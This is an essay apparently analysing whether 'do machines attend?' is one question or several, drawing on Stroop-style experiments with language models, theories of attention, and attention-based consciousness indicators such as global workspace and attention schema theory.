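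Hu's experiment is closer to silencing part of an animal's brain. In InternVL 3.5 4B, a small model, Hu found a group of internal features in layers 24 and 25 that responded to conflict. Removing them significantly increased errors on mismatched words but had little effect on matching ones. Something in the network therefore helps it handle conflict, even though nobody designed a part for executive control. The features are part of the model's representations, and the experiment doesn't show whether self-attention heads helped build them.

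## Whether "do machines attend?" is one question

One reader of Hu's experiment might conclude that the model had been attending to the ink, while another might accept every detail and still deny that the experiment has anything to do with attention. More experiments of the same sort wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two readers mean different things when they ask whether machines attend.

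### Three faults a question can have

A question is ill-posed if no answer to it could be right, usually because it assumes something false. It is ambiguous if the same sentence can express several questions. It is vague if it expresses a single question that has borderline cases.

"Is it hard?" can have any of these faults when an engineer asks it about steel and rubber. Suppose she means yield strength, the stress at which a material deforms permanently. A rubber band springs back until it snaps, so it has no yield strength, and her question is ill-posed for rubber.

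For steel, the question can be ambiguous. Heat treatment can multiply steel's yield strength while hardly changing how strongly it resists being stretched, the property engineers measure in rubber. Hardened steel is therefore much harder than softened steel by one standard and about equally hard by the other. If the engineer settles on yield strength, she may still hesitate to call a medium grade of steel hard, but then her question is vague and no longer ambiguous.

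The remedy for an ill-posed question is to replace it. For an ambiguous question, it is to say which meaning is intended, and for a vague one, it is to give the measurement or choose a cut-off. People can easily mistake ambiguity for vagueness and say that machines attend "to some extent". That answer combines different properties into one, like averaging a metal's yield strength with its resistance to stretching and calling the result its hardness.

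### What each position makes of the question

If attention didn't exist, "do machines attend?" would still have a right answer, "no", just as "does this candle contain phlogiston?" does, so denying that attention exists doesn't make the question ill-posed. But Taylor points out that eliminativists such as Hommel and colleagues want to drop the concept of attention, and that Anderson later called his own view "terminological eliminativism". They complain that the word has too many meanings, which would make the question ambiguous. Taylor reports that William Uttal listed 47 roles that researchers have given to attention.

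The eliminativists' complaint about circular explanations applies to a different question: "Did the model name the ink correctly because its attention was working?" That question presupposes a cause separate from the selection itself, so it is ill-posed if Anderson is right. Either way, eliminativists would ask narrower questions, such as which inputs change the output and what process gives some of them more influence. Hu's experiment helps answer these without anyone having to decide whether the model attends.

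For a conceptual pluralist, the question is incomplete until someone specifies a concept of attention. But choosing one of Taylor's three subconcepts doesn't help much, because each is tied to its own method and subjects. A language model has no gaze to track, so the standard for infants doesn't apply to it. It also has no visual cortex to scan, and a model that answers immediately takes no longer over a difficult item than over an easy one.

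Researchers can build a new standard, as they did for bees, and on Taylor's account they should choose one that suits what they want to find out. But a standard made for machines may be too easy to meet. If having self-attention is enough, every transformer attends by definition and there is nothing to discover.

A natural kind pluralist could accept that "attend" has one meaning. "Do machines attend?" would then be like "is it beyond the moon's orbit?", which has a clear answer, but little else follows from it.

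Wu thinks "do machines attend?" is one question, about whether a machine mentally selects a target to guide its behaviour. His definition has four parts: who attends, in what mode, to what target and for what response. When a language model reads an error message and corrects a line of code, the target and the response are easy to name. It is much harder to say whether the model is a subject that can attend, or whether processing text is a way of seeing, remembering or thinking. The model may be a borderline case of a subject, between a thermostat, which clearly isn't one, and a dog, which clearly is. So on Wu's view the question is vague at worst. He also defends only the claim that such selection is enough for attention, so lacking it would not by itself show that a machine doesn't attend.

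Other monists also think there is one question, but they disagree about what it is. Fazekas and Nanay would ask whether the system amplifies some of its inputs, and a transformer arguably does. Prinz would ask whether it makes information available to working memory, and it isn't obvious what would count as working memory in a language model. The question is therefore still ambiguous for someone who hasn't chosen between these theories.

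An adverbialist such as Mole would ask whether the machine does anything attentively, so the question is also incomplete until it names a task, just as "is she hurrying?" is. For Mole, a system does a task attentively if none of the resources it could knowingly devote to that task are busy with something else. A language model runs all its layers on every token, whatever the task. If it can't redirect any of them, none is ever busy with something else, and the model would count as attentive even while it gets most of a 40-word colour list wrong.

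Mole could reply that a system without resources it can redirect is neither attentive nor inattentive, as a stone is neither hasty nor patient. The question of whether a model by itself attends would then be ill-posed. The question would make more sense for a program that can start several copies of a model and decide what each works on. Such a program would be doing a task attentively if it assigned the copies knowingly and no copy that could help was busy elsewhere. It is much harder to establish that the program assigned them knowingly.

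### One agent and five questions

The pluralist's division of the question is the easiest to try out, because its parts correspond to things psychologists already measure. The example here is GPT-5 used as an agent, meaning that a program carries out the commands the model writes. Suppose a user asks it to find out why a booking website shows the wrong dates. The model writes a command to open a file, and the program runs it and adds the file's contents to the transcript. The model processes the longer transcript and writes its next command, and this repeats until it reports that it has finished. OpenAI has newer models, but Patel and colleagues tested GPT-5 on long lists of colour words.

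| Question | Answer for the agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it weight inputs differently? | Yes | The design of self-attention |
| Does a cue improve its performance? | Unknown | The text versions of the tests had no equivalent of the cueing advantage |
| Does it resolve conflict? | Partly | Large models do well on short items, but GPT-5 struggled with long lists |
| Does it keep ready over time? | Not the model by itself; unknown for the whole agent | A model computes nothing between one request and the next |
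| Does it select for its own actions? | Probably, if the goal counts as its own | It chooses which files to open and change |

Only the question about weighting has a plain "yes", and it is the least informative, since it would be true of any transformer.

An agent is a better subject for a cueing experiment than a model that answers a single prompt, because an agent's inputs arrive one after another. For example, a user might tell a coding agent that a bug is probably in a certain file. A correct hint would almost certainly save time, but it would also help an ideal searcher, by leaving fewer places to look. A fairer test would put the same ten files in the transcript every time, after a line naming the right file, a wrong file or no file. The researcher would count how often the agent found the bug in each case.

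The position of that line matters because each token can draw only on earlier ones. A hint before the files can affect how the model represents everything in them, while a hint after them can affect only how the model uses representations it has already computed. Researchers could use this difference to test whether a cue and a retro-cue help for the same reason.

Conflict can also arise in an agent's ordinary work, such as when a file contains an old comment telling programmers to delete a table that the user wants to keep. If the agent did well with mismatched colour words, that would be weak evidence that it would ignore the comment, because the colour test involves a much more familiar kind of conflict.

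Readiness is the hardest part to apply to a language model. People become more or less alert while they wait, but a model isn't running while it waits, and the numbers it learned in training stay the same from one request to the next. Asking how alert it has remained is ill-posed because it has no state that could rise or fall. The program around the model can wait for an event, but it doesn't become less alert either. The agent's performance could still get worse as the transcript grows. A researcher could test this with a task like the one with street scenes and mountains, giving the agent hundreds of routine entries to approve in one session and an occasional one to hold back.

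The agent clearly selects files and acts on them, so the last question depends on whether the actions are its own. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) discuss a similar problem in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* with PaLM-E, a language model that can direct a robot. Both the model and the unit that moved the robot had learned by imitating human behaviour. Because the system had not learned to pursue goals from its successes and failures, the researchers suggest that it arguably imitated planning. They think reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat outputs that bring rewards, is arguably enough for agency.

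OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train models like GPT-5, so the agent has a better claim than PaLM-E. It also runs tests on the website and changes its approach when they fail. The user sets its goal, but an employer also sets an employee's tasks, and nobody denies that she attends to them. So by the standard of Butlin and colleagues, the answer is probably yes. It remains open whether the agent meets Wu's stricter condition, that a subject does the selecting mentally.

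### What one answer shows about the others

A "yes" about weighting generally makes a "yes" to the other questions more likely only if attention is a natural kind and the machine belongs to it. The second condition matters because findings about one bird's wings carry over to other birds, but not necessarily to aeroplanes.

There is direct evidence against the inference from weighting to conflict. Qwen2-VL's success at naming ink colours changed greatly with the wording of its instructions, though its self-attention stayed the same, so knowing that a model weights its inputs is little help in predicting how well it will perform. Hou and colleagues' results offer no better support for such inferences, even for tasks that share the label "control".

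A "no" to one question is equally hard to extend to the others. GPT-5's trouble with long colour lists doesn't show that it would fail to use a hint or would choose the wrong file. Because being a natural kind is a matter of degree, some of these answers may still be weak evidence for others. But researchers would have to test many agents on all five questions to find out how weak, and the shared word "attention" is no substitute for those tests.

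### Attention in lists of consciousness indicators

The ambiguity has practical consequences when researchers assess AI systems for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They then derive a list of 14 indicators from several scientific theories. They consider a system with more of these indicators a better candidate for consciousness, but don't claim that any of them proves it. Three of the indicators mention attention, and each involves a different concept of it.

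Two of them come from global workspace theory, which holds that the mind contains many specialised modules that work in parallel and share information through a common workspace. On this theory, a state is conscious when it is in the workspace and therefore available to all the modules. The item labelled GWT-2 requires a workspace with limited capacity and "a selective attention mechanism" that determines what gets into it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), which applies the theory to agents built from language models, explains that selection is needed because the modules together can handle more or less unlimited information and the workspace can't.

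This is close to Broadbent's idea that attention deals with a bottleneck, an idea that Krauzlis and Rosenholtz have each questioned. Even if they are right about human attention, the item would still describe a possible machine. But that machine would need a bottleneck, and self-attention doesn't provide one.

The best candidate for a bottleneck in a transformer is the residual stream, the running set of representations that every layer reads from and adds to. It has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it. Butlin and colleagues reply that it has as many dimensions as the input to the whole system, so it may not limit anything. A deeper problem is that each layer affects only later layers, so no single workspace connects a fixed set of modules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the case weak, for much the same reasons. Also, in one version of the theory, information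 enters the workspace all at once or not at all, while self-attention gives each token a graded weight.

A system designed with a workspace might not use it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests this with a small model whose four modules can exchange information only through the workspace. The researchers encoded each record separately, so the model could answer a question that combined records only if information crossed between modules. When they relaxed the restrictions on the design, a trained model could bypass the workspace. So a system can have a selection mechanism in its design without selection being responsible for its answers, much as a monkey's visual cortex could show extra firing without the monkey detecting a change.

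GWT-4 requires what Butlin and colleagues call state-dependent attention. The workspace's selection must depend on the system's current state as well as on new inputs, and the system must be able to use this dependence to consult its modules one after another during a complex task. In their example, someone planning a dinner party might look in the fridge, remember what the guests like and imagine how the food will taste, all under the control of one goal. This is closer to endogenous attention than to a filter, and the requirement about complex tasks also resembles executive attention.

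A system can have some of these features without the others. One example is Perceiver, which passes inputs of many kinds through one small shared space. Butlin and colleagues think it arguably has a bottleneck and state-dependent selection. But it doesn't send the contents of the shared space back to its input modules, and people have to reset it before each new task, so it satisfies at most part of GWT-4.

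The researchers also suggest building state-dependent attention out of the queries and keys that transformers use. The workspace's current state would supply the query, each module would supply a key, and the modules would compete to contribute. Self-attention might or might not provide the attention GWT-4 describes, depending on how engineers connect it to the rest of the system, so its use alone isn't enough to conclude that a machine doesn't attend.

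The remaining item, AST-1, comes from attention schema theory, according to which consciousness depends on the brain's simplified model of its own attention. A machine satisfies AST-1 if it has a model that predicts its current state of attention and helps control it. Researchers have interpreted this requirement quite differently in two experiments.

Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network to catch a ball falling on an unpredictable path. The network received a noisy picture with one clear patch, an "attention spotlight", that it could learn to move. It learned the task much better when it also received a signal showing where the patch was. But moving a clear patch around a picture resembles moving one's eyes more than following an arrow with the eyes still, so this experiment uses something like the concept that researchers apply to infants. Liu and colleagues instead gave a system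 the engineers' kind of attention and a second network that learned to predict and influence that attention. Their system did better than the alternatives on tasks in which several agents interact.

Butlin and colleagues think Wilterson and Graziano's network partly meets AST-1. They object that it had no predictive model and that its spotlight belonged to the input, not to the network's internal processing. They think Liu and colleagues' system came closer, but warn that attention in AI is not perfectly analogous to attention in neuroscience. Both systems partly meet AST-1, but this does not show that they share an ability, because Wilterson and Graziano's network modelled the position of a patch in a picture and Liu and colleagues' system modelled its own internal weights.

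Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscience and machine learning have distinct concepts of attention, and that neuroscience has so many varieties that it isn't straightforward to say which artificial form is closest. They also admit that their descriptions of the indicators are ambiguous, and explain that more precise ones would go beyond the theories and usually have less evidence behind them. This is a reasonable defence of some ambiguity, but not of ambiguity in the word "attention", because specifying which concept an indicator needs would often only spell out what the theory already implies.

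Errors are easy to make when the sense of "attention" is left unstated. Someone who assumed that self-attention was the attention in both GWT-2 and GWT-4 would credit every transformer with two of the 14 indicators just because engineers use the same word. Butlin and colleagues don't make this mistake.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), the follow-up, presents the indicators as a way of adjusting one's estimate of the probability that a system is conscious. It therefore matters whether the attention indicators count as separate pieces of evidence. If the kinds of attention they require tend to occur together, a system that meets one is more likely to meet another, so the second adds less evidence. If they occur independently, each needs its own support.

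The problem is likely to grow as researchers draw on more theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends the approach to theories in which a system's body or material matters to consciousness. A theory that tied consciousness to wakefulness, for example, would need the concept of alertness, which none of the three items uses and which hardly applies to a model that is switched off between requests.

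### Has the question been split too far?

A monist could object that the five questions are parts of one question. An agent that follows a hint, ignores a misleading comment and opens the right file is doing one thing, selecting a target to act on. The hint favours one target and the comment favours another, and the agent selects between them by giving the hint and the comment unequal weight. A doctor who tests how well a patient sees colour, movement and fine detail doesn't conclude that "can she see?" was a bad question.

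The comparison is fair, and it explains why four of the five rows in the table seem to belong together. It also shows a fault in splitting, which has no obvious place to stop, so a pluralist needs a reason to stop at five. Conflict, for example, divides into conflict between a word and its colour and conflict between arrows, and each of these divides again by the length of the list.

One sensible rule is to stop dividing when findings carry over. By that rule, the monist's single function doesn't yet justify merging the rows, because systems can perform the same function by entirely different methods. The doctor can rely on "she can see" because human eyes and brains are much alike, so a patient who reads small print can usually tell a moving car from a parked one. Knowing that GPT-5 selects a file to edit doesn't support a similar prediction about how it will handle a misleading comment.

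Researchers could look for such support more easily in a model than in a person, because they can remove a feature, run the test and put the feature back. They could begin with the features that Hu found in layers 24 and 25. If removing them made the model worse at both using a hint and naming mismatched ink, but left its reading and arithmetic intact, at least two of the questions would have the same answer for that model. If the hint helped as much as before, the monist could still say that the model performs one function in both cases, but anyone predicting its behaviour would need to treat the questions separately.
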